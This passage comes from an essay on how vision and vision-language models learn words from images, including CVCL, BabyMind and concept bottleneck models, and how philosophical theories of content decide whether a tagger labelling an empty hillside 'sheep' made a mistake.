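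Their model, CVCL, works like a small CLIP. Its vision network first learned from the child's video without words. The researchers then froze nearly all of that network and trained the model to give each frame an embedding similar to that of the words spoken at about the same time, with nothing in the design to favour whole objects.

To test a word, the researchers gave the model four pictures, only one of which showed the named thing. The model was correct if that picture's embedding was the closest to the word's, so guessing would score 25%. One test used 22 words and frames from the child's own video, and the other used 64 words and photographs of single objects on white backgrounds.

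| Model | Child's own scenes | Objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL with the speech shuffled among the frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Linear probe trained on labelled pictures | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The shuffled version scored close to chance, so CVCL learned from how words were paired with scenes. The two tests differ in more than their backgrounds, so CVCL's low score on white backgrounds may not mean that the words had become tied to the child's home. The white-background test has more words, some with only three training examples, and its objects were new to CVCL. CLIP had trained on many pictures like those in the test.

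The higher score is also hard to interpret. Some of the 22 words, such as "kitchen" and "road", name settings, and others name things that probably always appeared in the same place. "Crib" had three training examples, yet when Silva and colleagues retrained CVCL, it picked the right picture for "crib" in 94% of trials. If the pictures showed one crib in one bedroom, the model could have found the crib by recognising the room.

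One of the model's failures closely resembles the sheep tags. The adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so CVCL came to associate the word with the sand. Vong and colleagues explain that the training method allows this because it pushes a word away only from frames that the word doesn't accompany, so two words that accompany the same frames can both end up near the same thing. Mutual exclusivity would work against this error, since the sand already had a name.

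The vision network may have represented both hands and sand but received the word at the wrong moments, so the wrong association doesn't show that it confused the two. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, looked inside CVCL for categories it had formed without being given their names. They used CLIP to name each of the network's units according to the pictures that activated it, and found units for things whose names never appear in the transcripts, such as rugs.

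This evidence is weaker than it seems. Slightly less than half of the 200 object names in the test collection were given to at least one unit, but so were about 28% in a copy of the network with random weights. Ke and colleagues also used the units to choose among four pictures and report good results for unheard words. However, they had named the units with the help of the same collection, which gives the units an advantage in the test.

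### More children, and speech about absent things

Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the experiment with automatic transcripts of more than 500 hours of video from three children, including the original child. They trained separate models on each child's video and tested them on 41 words, using frames from the same child's recordings. The best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. On white backgrounds, the original child's models scored 36–37%, and the other two children's models averaged 30% and 28%. The basic result therefore isn't limited to one family, but the models for two of the three children barely recognised objects outside the home.

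More video from the original child didn't help much. A model trained on about three and a half times as much data as the first CVCL scored 63.2% on the original 22 words. Vong and Lake suggest that the additional scenes were much like the earlier ones. More photographs of sheep on grass would likewise add little to a dataset that already has many of them.

They attribute the differences between children to how often the speech matched the view. The first child's data had 9,320 closely matched pairs of frame and utterance, the second's had 3,514, and the third's had 3,223. The models' performance follows the same order, but the gaps in performance don't match the gaps in data very well. The second child's model did almost as well as the first's with little more than a third as many matched pairs, and it did clearly better than the third child's model with only 9% more.

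Adults often talk about things that a child can't see. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) took recordings from 19 children, with 325 hours of speech, and used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched the frames recorded during it. On average, only 12.64% of adult utterances were a close match. One parent talked about the cows the child would see in Ohio, much as a caption might mention animals outside the frame.

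CLIP's scores can also reflect an object's usual scene rather than the object itself. When a parent asked "Should I get you a fork?", CLIP gave the kitchen scene a fairly high score although no fork was visible. Errors like this would inflate the 12.64% figure. Other errors would lower it, because CLIP gave low scores to some pairs that people could match, and the researchers didn't count objects that came into view just after somebody named them.

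A recogniser trained on labelled pictures therefore gets clearer information about what words refer to than a child does. Vong and colleagues estimate that one labelled picture was worth at least seven examples from natural speech. If children still separate objects from settings better, it is probably not because they hear the words at more informative moments.

### Movement, handling and correction

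Children see things move. When a sheep walks across a field, its head, legs and body move together while the grass stays still, so the child gets evidence about where the animal ends even if no one names it. If the sheep goes through a gate and up a road, the child also sees the same animal in different settings. A collection of unrelated photographs doesn't show that the sheep on the road is the one that was in the field.

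Silva and colleagues tried to add some of this to CVCL. Their version, BabyMind, takes several frames from around the time of an utterance. A segmentation program, which outlines the separate things in a picture, supplies up to 24 regions per frame. BabyMind averages the embedding inside each outline and links similar regions across frames into a single tracked object. It then compares the utterance with all the tracked objects and combines the similarities *a* into one score:

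*S* = *τ* × log(e^(*a*<sub>1</sub>/*τ*) + e^(*a*<sub>2</sub>/*τ*) + …)

The researchers set *τ* to 0.05, which makes the score almost equal to the highest similarity. If three objects have similarities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, *S* is about 0.6, whereas their average is 0.3. So the utterance needs to match only one object in view, and training doesn't push it towards everything else in the frame. BabyMind also has an option for "no object in view", and a further step moves the embedding of the whole frame towards the best-matching object. With these choices, the researchers in effect built in a whole-object assumption.

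It raised accuracy on 15 of the original words only slightly, from 70.2% to 72.8%. "Hand" rose from 23% to 31% and "basket" from 29% to 42%, while "ball" fell from 86% to 75%. These figures come from one training run of each model, with 100 trials per word, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Without the linking across frames, the model still scored 72.1%, so most of the gain came from the outlines.

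On white backgrounds, the score rose only from 34.3% to 35.4%, a smaller gain than one would expect if background had been the main obstacle. Background could still be a cause, because BabyMind calculates the embedding of the whole frame before averaging inside the outlines, and Meivar and Avidan found that a region's embedding can contain a lot of information about its surroundings. The final test also uses only the whole-frame embedding.

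Children see events in order and can't replay them. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a model that learns from the same kind of video in a single pass, in the order the child experienced it, and can draw on stored earlier examples. It did much better than CVCL trained in a single pass, but worse than CVCL trained in the usual way. So such models can learn in a child's order, but so far this hasn't made them better at learning words.

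When an adult points, a child can see which thing a word refers to. *How children learn to understand language meanings* (Grossberg, 2023) presents a theoretical model in which joint attention, where child and adult attend to the same thing, is one of the processes that make word learning possible. A camera on the child's head records some effects of joint attention, because the child turns towards what the adult is showing. CVCL benefits indirectly from the child's attention and actions, as Vong and colleagues acknowledge, but it can't look where somebody points or walk round an object to see the back.

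A child can put a toy sheep on the carpet, in the bath or under a bed, and so see it in settings that farm photographs never show. Drawings in picture books can also show sheep in unusual places. Many children in towns probably meet the word "sheep" through toys and books long before they see a flock, so they may have had fewer chances than a photo tagger to associate it with grass.

Children also get corrected. If a child calls a goat a sheep and somebody says "that's a goat", the child learns that this similar animal is not a sheep. Parents let many such mistakes pass, and these corrections help more with telling sheep from goats than with telling sheep from fields. Still, a tagger that learned from its users' corrections would soon get some photos of empty hillsides marked "no sheep", a label that captions almost never provide.

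We can't tell from these studies which of the differences matters most, because nobody has raised a child without moving objects, and BabyMind adds only a rough version of one of the differences. Each of them could in principle help to separate a sheep from its setting without requiring a definition.

### Classification by description

A definition might still help a network that has none of these advantages. In 2022, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick tried this with CLIP. They had the language model GPT-3 list visible features of each category, then used CLIP to compare the picture with every feature on the list. For "sheep", the features might be a woolly coat, hooves and a long face. The score of a category *c* for a picture *x* is the average match over its *n* features *d*:

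*s*(*c*, *x*) = (1/*n*) × the sum over all *d* of sim(*x*, "*c*, which has *d*")

The classifier chooses the category with the highest average. This method improved CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by a few percentage points. It also appeared to make the classifier's choices explainable, since people could see that a picture matched "woolly coat" better than "hooves".

Karsten Roth and colleagues cast doubt on this interpretation in 2023. They replaced the features with random words and strings of characters, and accuracy improved about as much on average. This is probably because averaging over several phrases makes the text side of the comparison more reliable, whatever the phrases contain. Every phrase also includes the category's name, so comparing a picture with "sheep, which has" followed by nonsense still mostly measures how well the picture matches "sheep". If CLIP associates that word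 with grass, that association affects all the phrases.

Their result shows that a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that CLIP has checked a picture for wool, though descriptions may still be useful. A stricter test would leave out the name and have CLIP find "a woolly animal with hooves and a long face" in all four kinds of picture. Even then, the result would depend on how CLIP had learned "woolly", since it learned that word from captions too, and many of the woolly things in its training pictures were presumably in fields.

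### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes the definition part of the recogniser. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. The model works in two stages:

*c* = *g*(*x*), then *y* = *f*(*c*)

The first network, *g*, turns a picture *x* into a list *c* of scores for attributes that people have chosen, such as "has wool" and "has hooves". The second, *f*, predicts the label *y* from this list alone. Training requires pictures labelled with both the attributes and *y*. If the model labels a sheep as a dog, a user can look at the attribute scores, correct the one for wool and see whether the label changes.

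Grass can't directly affect the label unless someone puts "grass" on the list of attributes. It can still affect the label indirectly, through the other attributes, because *g* is an ordinary image network that learns "has wool" from labels for whole pictures. If nearly all the wool in the training pictures is on sheep in fields, *g* can learn to predict wool when it detects a field.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, found errors of this kind. They trained a network to predict 112 attributes, such as belly colour and bill shape, using 11,788 photographs of birds. When they edited the bill out of a photograph, the network still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It did the same for two of these attributes when the whole head was missing.

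That example comes from hand-edited pictures, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. To measure it more broadly, the researchers took pairs of attributes and compared how well the network did on pictures that had both or neither with how well it did on pictures that had only one, the equivalent of sheep without fields or fields without sheep. If the network recognised each attribute separately, it should do equally well on both groups. For strongly correlated attributes, it did worse on pictures with only one.

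The digits 1 and 2 often occur together in the researchers' collection of German traffic signs. Removing the 1 from a sign hardly changed the network's scores for either digit, but removing the 2 changed both. The predictor for "1" therefore seemed to rely on the 2, although the results varied a lot among the five networks the researchers trained.

The researchers then generated pictures of six solid shapes so they could control how often two shapes appeared together. One pair was a torus (a doughnut-shaped ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). When the two always appeared together in training, the network learned only the torus. On new pictures in which the shapes varied independently, it was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

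Accuracy sometimes fell for other attributes too. When cubes always appeared with a torus, the network failed to learn cubes, and its accuracy for cylinders fell to 77.2% even though cylinders varied freely. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders share visual features, and that the network hadn't learned these features because it didn't need them for cubes. Training a separate network for each shape raised accuracy for cylinders by 21 percentage points but hardly improved it for cubes.

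The researchers improved accuracy by giving more weight in training to the informative pictures, those with only one of the two shapes. When the correlation between torus and icosphere was 0.94, they counted these pictures 14 times as heavily, and accuracy for the icosphere rose from 71.9% to 80.6%. This method can't help when the two shapes always appear together, because no picture has only one of them.

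An invented example shows why a longer definition may not help. Suppose a model tags a picture "sheep" if it detects at least three of four attributes: wool, hooves, four legs and a long face. Each detector wrongly reports its attribute in 30% of empty fields. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the model tags only 8% of empty fields "sheep". If all four respond to the same kind of grass, they make their mistakes in the same fields, and the model tags 30% of them "sheep", as many as it would with a single detector.

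### Attributes with a place in the picture

One response is to require that a model predict an attribute from the part of the picture where it appears. A prediction of "wool" should depend on the fleece, and changing a distant tree shouldn't affect it. Naveen Raman and colleagues call this property locality. They changed parts of pictures that should have been irrelevant to an attribute and found that many concept models lacked locality.

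In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) built a bottleneck model that produces a map for each attribute instead of a single score. They circled one point at a time in red on each training picture and used CLIP to measure how well the circled picture matched each attribute, such as "wool". They then trained a layer to produce the same maps from an ordinary network's features. A final layer averages each map into one number and computes the label from a weighted sum of a few of these numbers.

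The model thus gives an attribute and a location for each answer. If "wool" was strong on a patch of lawn, a user can lower it there and see whether the label changes. Benou and Riklin Raviv report higher accuracy than earlier bottleneck models without maps, and in some cases higher than the original network. They needed no human labels for the attributes.

However, the attribute list partly restores the problem that a definition is supposed to solve. GPT writes the list for each category in response to three requests: the features most important for recognising it, the broader classes it belongs to, and the things most commonly seen around it. The third request could well add "pasture" to the list for sheep, which would then describe photographs of sheep rather than sheep themselves. A user can at least see this dependence on the setting by reading the weight that connects "pasture" with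 "sheep", and can remove it by setting that weight to zero.

The maps are also less local than they look. CLIP receives the whole picture even when part of it is circled, so its score for a circled fleece can depend on the field outside the circle. As with DINOv2's rabbit features, the evidence for an attribute may come from outside the area where its map is strong. To test whether the wool map depends on wool, one would have to remove the wool or change the field, then compute the map again.

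### Stating a definition and applying it

Image-language models have much better access to definitions than these systems do. Their training text includes dictionaries, encyclopedias and farming manuals, and any recent model can define a sheep as a hoofed, grass-eating mammal that people keep for wool and meat. Yet these models still report objects that are not in the image, and they do so more often when the image shows the object's usual setting.

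A model can state a definition of "sheep" without a picture, by continuing a text in a way that resembles many texts it has trained on. To apply the definition, it has to determine from the picture whether there is a hoofed animal with wool, and base its answer on that. It can fail because the vision network doesn't detect the wool, because it detects wool that isn't there, or because the field in the picture outweighs correct information about the animal. A better definition wouldn't fix the first two failures.

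Hosseini and colleagues' experiment with bird composites comes closest to a direct test, because the question included a definition of "waterbird" with a list of species. Qwen still mistook landbirds for waterbirds far more often on water backgrounds than on land backgrounds. Difficulty in telling the species apart can't explain this difference by itself, because both backgrounds showed the same kinds of bird.

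But the experiment doesn't show which step failed. The water may have changed how the vision network represented the bird, so that a landbird looked like a duck. Or the vision network may have represented the bird correctly and the language model given more weight to the water than to the list of species. Asking Qwen to name the species before answering would help distinguish these explanations. If it named a landbird and then called it a waterbird, it would have failed to apply the definition it was given.

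Language models make that second kind of mistake even when no pictures are involved. In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models usually defined the concepts correctly but often made mistakes when sorting examples or producing new ones. So poor vision isn't necessarily the reason a model can define a word but misapply it, although these abstract concepts may be harder to apply than "sheep".

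There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that measures both abilities in the same image-language model for ordinary objects, though it would be easy to run one. One could ask a model to define a sheep, then show it all four kinds of picture and ask separately about each part of its definition, such as whether there is an animal and whether it has wool or hooves. In a separate conversation, one would show it the same pictures and ask whether there is a sheep. If the model reported wool on an empty hillside, its use of attributes would be tied to the setting in the same way as its use of nouns. If it reported no animal in a picture but still reported a sheep, it would have failed to combine the right definition with the right information about the picture.

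## What a word learned from examples refers to

In the post that Nautilus reprinted, Shane wrote that the network hadn't realised that "sheep" means the animal. She also thought it had tagged a wet hillside "rainbow" without realising that the band of colours is essential. She assumes, naturally enough for an English word like "sheep", that each tag has a correct meaning, which the network failed to learn. The network had only labelled pictures to learn from, and the rule it learned also covers some empty hillsides. Perhaps "sheep" means something else in the network's vocabulary, in which case the tag was correct.

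Philosophers use "content" for what a word or an internal state represents, and "referent" for the thing in the world that a word stands for. The content determines what counts as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. The weather that makes this belief true might make it false if its content were that today is hot. The table shows what would count as a mistake for the tag "sheep" under four contents it might have.

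| Possible content | Tagging an empty hillside | Not tagging a sheep in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | mistake | mistake |
| Sheep or empty green field | correct | mistake |
| Green field, with or without sheep | correct | correct |
| Picture that people label "sheep" | mistake, if people look closely | mistake |

All four rows fit a picture of a sheep in a green field, so the most common kind of training picture doesn't favour any of them. A theory of content has to specify some fact about the tagger, its training or its users that makes one row correct.

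The printed tag and the internal state that triggers it may also differ in content. The tag could mean "sheep" because Microsoft put an English word on its list, just as a red octagon by the road means "stop" only because people have agreed that it does. Most of the theories below were built for thoughts, which seem to have content without any such agreement. A tagger's nearest thing to a thought is the internal state that triggers the tag, or "sheep state" for short.

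### The disjunction problem

A theory of content has to allow for mistakes. The simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it in the way that smoke in a forest means fire, doesn't allow for them, because smoke can't misrepresent its cause.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains it with a person who sees a fox in poor light and takes it for a dog. Dogs and foxes both cause this mental state, so why does it mean "dog", which makes it a mistake, rather than "dog or fox", which would make it correct? Fodor called this the disjunction problem because any apparent error becomes correct if its cause is added to the content with an "or".

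If the sheep state represents everything that causes it, then Azure was not mistaken when it tagged the hillside "sheep", and no tagger has ever made a mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies this problem to machine learning and holds that any theory of representation has to address it.

Two more of the encyclopedia's test cases apply to image models. In the first, a question about what kind of animal is called Fido can make somebody think of a dog, but the thought isn't about the question. Similarly, asking an image-language model whether there is a sheep in a field can activate its sheep state, but the state doesn't represent the question. In the second case, a sheep causes the sheep state through light, a lens and a grid of pixels, and something has to make the state represent the animal instead of the pixels. According to the encyclopedia, there is no generally accepted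 theory of which causes determine content.

### Quine's rabbit

An older puzzle would remain even if a tagger never made a mistake. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit parts" or "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's life, would fit as well. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so the linguist can't tell by pointing which of the three the word refers to.

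The linguist could point at a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But he needs to know which native phrase means "is the same as". If he translates that phrase as "belongs together with", "rabbit parts" still fits everything the speaker says. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

The philosopher Frances Egan raises the same difficulty for theories of mental content, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*. The natural relations that are supposed to connect a mental state with cows also connect it with cow stages and the rest.

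Quine's puzzle would still apply to a tagger that was right about all four kinds of picture. "Sheep stage" is not such a strange candidate for what its word "sheep" refers to if it receives only single photographs, since each one shows an animal at a single moment. A tagger that only prints words from a list also has no phrase for "the same sheep", so the linguist couldn't begin his second round of questions. He could put those questions to an image-language model, but he would then have to interpret the model's use of "same".

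An empty hillside, however, contains no sheep, no attached sheep parts and no sheep stages, so Azure's "sheep" tag is wrong on every one of Quine's readings. His alternatives to "sheep" apply only where there are sheep, whereas "sheep or empty green field" also applies where there are none. Only this second kind of alternative matters for the hillside.

### What the state indicated during training

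Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that learning fixes the content of a mental state. While a child is learning a word, a teacher makes sure that the child's mental state responds only to the right things. The state keeps that content after the lesson, so any later response to something else is a mistake.

Dretske's theory suits machines better than people in one respect. A standard objection to it is that nobody can say when a child's learning ends, but this hardly affects a tagger, because a company stops training it on a particular day.

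On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state, the probability of its being so is 1. In the invented training set of 21,000 pictures, the rule with the fewest mistakes was to tag every field and nothing else. A sheep state that follows this rule is active for 1,200 training pictures, all of which show fields but only 800 of which show sheep. The state therefore carried information about fields and not about sheep. Surprisingly, this means that the tag on Shane's hillside was correct, because it reported a field.

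If the training set had instead contained no empty fields, the state would have carried both pieces of information, and Fodor's main objection would apply. He imagined a pupil who has just finished learning "dog" and meets a fox. The fox would have triggered the same state if it had turned up a day earlier, during the lessons, so one could equally say that the pupil had learned "dog or fox". Likewise, an empty field on the last day of training would have triggered the sheep state. We can't answer the objection by saying that the teacher meant "dog", because the theory is supposed to explain where meaning comes from.

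The labels used to train a tagger physically change the network. The first training set had 400 pictures of empty fields labelled "not sheep", and each one adjusted the network's weights slightly to make the tag "sheep" less likely. Under theories based on function, these corrections help determine what the network's state refers to even if they failed to change what it responded to. Under Dretske's early theory, they don't in that case.

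### Which link depends on which

Fodor's own answer from 1987 onwards, which he called asymmetric dependence, leaves history out. Foxes can trigger somebody's "dog" state only because dogs can. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped. A state means "dog" if dogs trigger it, everything else that triggers it does so only because dogs do, and this dependence holds now rather than only describing how the links arose.

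We can test the dependence in the invented tagger with arithmetic. It printed the tag whenever its score, *z* = wool + 3 × field − 2, was above zero.

| Change to the tagger | Sheep in a field | Empty field | Sheep indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *z* = 2, tag | *z* = 1, tag | *z* = −1, no tag |
| Wool weight set to 0 | *z* = 1, tag | *z* = 1, tag | *z* = −2, no tag |
| Field weight set to 0 | *z* = −1, no tag | *z* = −2, no tag | *z* = −1, no tag |

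Without the wool weight, the tagger still tags empty fields, so its response to fields doesn't depend on its response to sheep. Without the field weight, it tags nothing, so sheep trigger the tag only because fields do. This asymmetric dependence is the reverse of what Shane's view requires. By Fodor's test, the tag means "green field", and the tagger labeled the hillside correctly.

The test gives a different result when resemblance causes the error. A second tagger might ignore fields, rely on wool, and tag a white poodle "sheep" because its coat looks woolly. Setting the tagger's weight on wool to zero removes the tag from both sheep and poodles, while training it to distinguish poodles from sheep removes the tag only from poodles. Tagging poodles therefore depends on tagging sheep, so the test counts the poodle tag as a mistake, though it does not count errors caused by the setting as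 mistakes.

Fodor excluded dependence that is only historical. The tagger's response to grass depends on sheep in this way, because it developed only because the training pictures showed sheep on grass. Many people will feel that excluding this dependence gets the hillside wrong, since it looks like the kind Fodor needed, but a conditioned response shows why he excluded it. A dog that hears a bell before every meal comes to salivate at the bell only because food already made it salivate. If historical dependence were enough, the salivation would mean "food", but salivation isn't a thought about anything.

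Real networks may be less clear-cut than the invented tagger. In the Waterbirds experiments, the bird and the background could each raise the score on its own, so neither link seems more basic than the other. Under Fodor's theory, the state may then have no content.

Critics have also asked why such dependences should exist in a brain. A brain state is a physical event that many things could cause directly, including a drug or an electrode. The obvious reason that the link from foxes to the state depends on the link from dogs is that the person mistakes foxes for dogs, but that explanation assumes the content it is supposed to produce. A tagger is even easier to interfere with, since an engineer can type in a different embedding. Sheep also affect a tagger only through pixels. If someone sheared and dyed every sheep, sheep would no longer trigger the tag, but the old pixel patterns still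 would. By Fodor's test, that would count in favour of the tag referring to the pixel patterns.

### What training selected

Theories based on function start from the idea that a heart can fail to pump blood and still have the function of pumping it. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander applied this idea to content. Suppose some rabbits are born with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs catch fewer of these rabbits, so the neurons spread through the population. The neurons now have the function of registering dogs, and they malfunction when they fire in response to a bush.

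The standard example is a frog that strikes at passing flies. It also strikes at shadows and pellets, as Cojocariu (2026) recounts in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, and a frog that did this too often would starve. The state that triggers the strike might represent flies, food, or small dark moving things. These nearly always coincided in the frog's pond, so selection would have favoured the same neurons whichever of the three the state represented. Neander preferred the small dark thing because the frog's visual system responds to it, while Millikan preferred food because the rest of the frog needs the state to lead to food. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls this indeterminacy one of the most prominent objections to theories of what such states represent. He argues that earlier accounts can't solve it and offers his own.

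Training resembles selection closely enough for the theory to apply, because it keeps the weights that bring scores closer to the labels. Training selected against weights that tagged an empty field as "sheep" when its label was "not sheep", so on this theory the tag on Shane's hillside is an error, however often the tagger makes such errors. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a prey animal may repeatedly mistake harmless things for predators, because a false alarm harms it much less than a missed predator, but its state still represents predators.

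As with the frog, it is unclear what the function was. It could have been to detect sheep or to match the annotators' labels, and the two give the same result as long as the labels are right. Where annotators mistook goats for sheep, training favoured matching the label over detecting sheep, which supports the last row of the first table. If every training picture of a field had also contained sheep, training could not have distinguished "sheep" from "field".

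Neander's and Millikan's accounts of the frog also give different answers for the tagger. The network responds mainly to green fields, so by Neander's standard the state probably represents those. Millikan's standard depends on what the state's users need it to go with, and the people who use the tag need it to go with sheep. But this answer relies on people who already understand the word. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the more general objection that selection can fix the content of a state only in a system that already uses content, so it can't explain how the first content arose. This is a good objection to a theory of where all meaning comes from, but a weaker one to an account of what this tag means, given that people use it.

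The view that content depends on history also has an odd consequence. In the Swampman thought experiment, chance assembles an exact physical copy of a person. On this view, the copy's thoughts at first have no content because it has no history of selection. Likewise, if a network's random starting numbers happened to equal Azure's trained ones, it would print the same tags, but they would mean nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning as well as evolution can give something a function, accepts that the copy would have no settled content at first. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published in 2021), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, calls this result arguably bad.

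The history of how a word was learned may also make it refer to something other than the visible world. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory examines one algorithm that learns word embeddings from text and concludes that the embeddings describe the contexts in which the words appear. By a similar argument, a contrastive image-text model's embedding of "sheep" would represent facts about which pictures have "sheep" in their captions. A picture captioned "sheep" that shows no sheep would then not be a counterexample.

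### What the annotators meant

In 1975 Hilary Putnam argued that what goes on in a speaker's head doesn't settle what a word refers to. He imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. People there and people here could have exactly the same idea of the liquid, yet each group's word refers to the liquid around them. Reference also depends on other speakers. Most people who buy gold can't test it, but their word "gold" refers to gold because others in their community can. Saul Kripke gave a related account of names, in which each speaker inherits a name's referent from earlier speakers. Such views are called externalism.

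On this view, the tag is wrong. The tagger took over the English word "sheep" from the people who labelled the pictures, and they used it to refer to sheep. Whatever rule the tagger uses, it applied their word to a hillside with no sheep on it. This view fits Shane's remark best.

It assumes, though, that a tagger can borrow a word from the people who use it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), by Mandelkern and Linzen, defends this assumption for language models. They argue that if a model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" for the mathematician Peano, then the model's uses of the name also refer to him, even if it has no information about him. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that this doesn't follow from externalism. Kripke required anyone who borrows a name to intend to use it as the others do, and a model without intentions can't meet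 that condition. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), add that Putnam had a similar requirement. They consider it an open question whether language models could meet it and would like to see experiments on how models defer to people about what words mean.

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Patrick Butlin argues that a pure language model such as GPT-3 can't understand human language, because it performs only linguistic tasks, but that a chatbot could share our concepts. He draws partly on Tyler Burge's 1979 example of a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the man's belief is false, but it is still a belief about arthritis. Butlin treats a chatbot's lack of eyes and ears as another form of incomplete understanding, which needn't prevent it from having a concept.

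An image tagger processes pictures but cannot hold a conversation, which makes it almost the reverse of Butlin's chatbot. Like the patient, it applies a word too broadly. But the patient will give up his belief when a doctor explains what arthritis is, and this is much of the reason for thinking that he meant arthritis all along. Nobody can explain anything to Azure's tagger, whereas an image-language model accepts corrections within a conversation, although it may accept wrong ones just as readily.

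Cappelen and Dever deal with the missing intentions differently. They assume that an AI system's outputs mean what they seem to mean, and ask how theories made for people must change to explain this. They remove some of the human features from Kripke's picture and use ideas about function to explain how a state can apply a property to a thing, as well as stand for it. Applying a property matters for the tagger because, even if "sheep" refers to sheep, the tag could mean only that there are some in the area. The weak point is the initial assumption. Cappelen and Dever describe how outputs could mean what they seem to mean, but don't give a reader who doubts this a reason to believe that they do.

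The meaning of the printed tag is easier to settle. Like a stop sign, the tag can mean something without having intentions. Azure gave its customers the English tag "sheep" for a picture that had no sheep in it. That error justifies a complaint to Microsoft, but it doesn't settle what the network's internal state represents.

### Where the theories disagree

The table applies each theory to the invented tagger.

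| What fixes the content | Content | Tag on an empty hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Information carried in training (Dretske) | green field | correct |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | green field | correct |
| Function, judged by what the network responds to (Neander) | probably green field | correct |
| Function, judged by what users need (Millikan) | sheep | mistake |
| The annotators' usage (Putnam) | sheep | mistake |

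The first three accounts look mainly at what the network responds to, while the last two bring in people as well. The two groups also describe a repair differently. If an engineer refits the network's last step on balanced pictures so that the tag depends only on wool, then by Fodor's test the tag's meaning has changed from "green field" to "sheep". On Putnam's view, the tag meant "sheep" from the beginning and has become more reliable.

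More test pictures couldn't decide between these descriptions, because both fit every tag the tagger prints. An engineer who wants to predict the next tag does better with "green field", but a blind person who relies on the tag needs to know how often it accompanies actual sheep. It seems reasonable to say that the printed word means "sheep", that the network's state means "green field", and that the product is faulty because the two don't match.

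### From symbols to vectors

AI researchers usually call this question the symbol grounding problem, a name from a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each unknown word leads only to more unknown words, so the reader never learns what any of them stand for. Harnad thought that the programs of his day were in this position, and that their symbols had meaning only for the people who read them.

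Harnad proposed connecting symbols to the senses by having a neural network find the features that stay the same across sensory images of a category, then attaching a name to those features. An image tagger does roughly this. Azure's sheep tags on empty hillsides show a gap in the proposal, because grass is about as constant in ordinary photographs of sheep as any feature of the animal. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, through sensing and acting, from indirect grounding, through words. To pass his test for direct grounding, a robot must be able to do what people do as well as talk as they do. If that included shearing sheep, the robot would have to tell the animal from the grass.

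Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that modern networks face the same problem, with lists of numbers in place of symbols. They distinguish five things that people call grounding: connecting a word to the world, to sensory states, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, or to a store of facts. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, connects the system to something outside it. Linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog raises the question of what makes the image about dogs.

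They illustrate this with an imaginary implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A network trained on millions of such recordings could continue any of them convincingly, and its words would be richly linked to sights and movements. But it would still be predicting recordings, much as a language model predicts text. So sensory input isn't sufficient for reference, and they argue that it isn't necessary either. Few people have been near enriched uranium, but others can still talk about it because they learned the word through people who have. Text could give a language model the same indirect connection.

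In their view, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and if selection or learning has kept it because it carries that information. They think some chatbots meet this second condition through training on human ratings. When raters reward true answers, success depends on how the world is and not just on which word comes next. More tentatively, they allow that prediction alone can be enough in narrow areas. Coelho Mollo and Millière's later post about the paper gives the example of networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. These networks develop states that track the position on the board and affect their output.

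These conditions don't settle the hillside case. Training gave the invented tagger's field number a large weight because fields often appeared with the label "sheep". The number carried some information about sheep, and training kept it for that reason, so it arguably represents sheep badly as well as fields perfectly. Li and colleagues' training on 600 questions, in which the scene usually suggested the wrong answer, is a clearer case. If the model didn't learn the opposite shortcut, this training kept states because they tracked objects despite their settings. On this account, the choice of training pictures affects what a model's states represent as well as how often the model is right.

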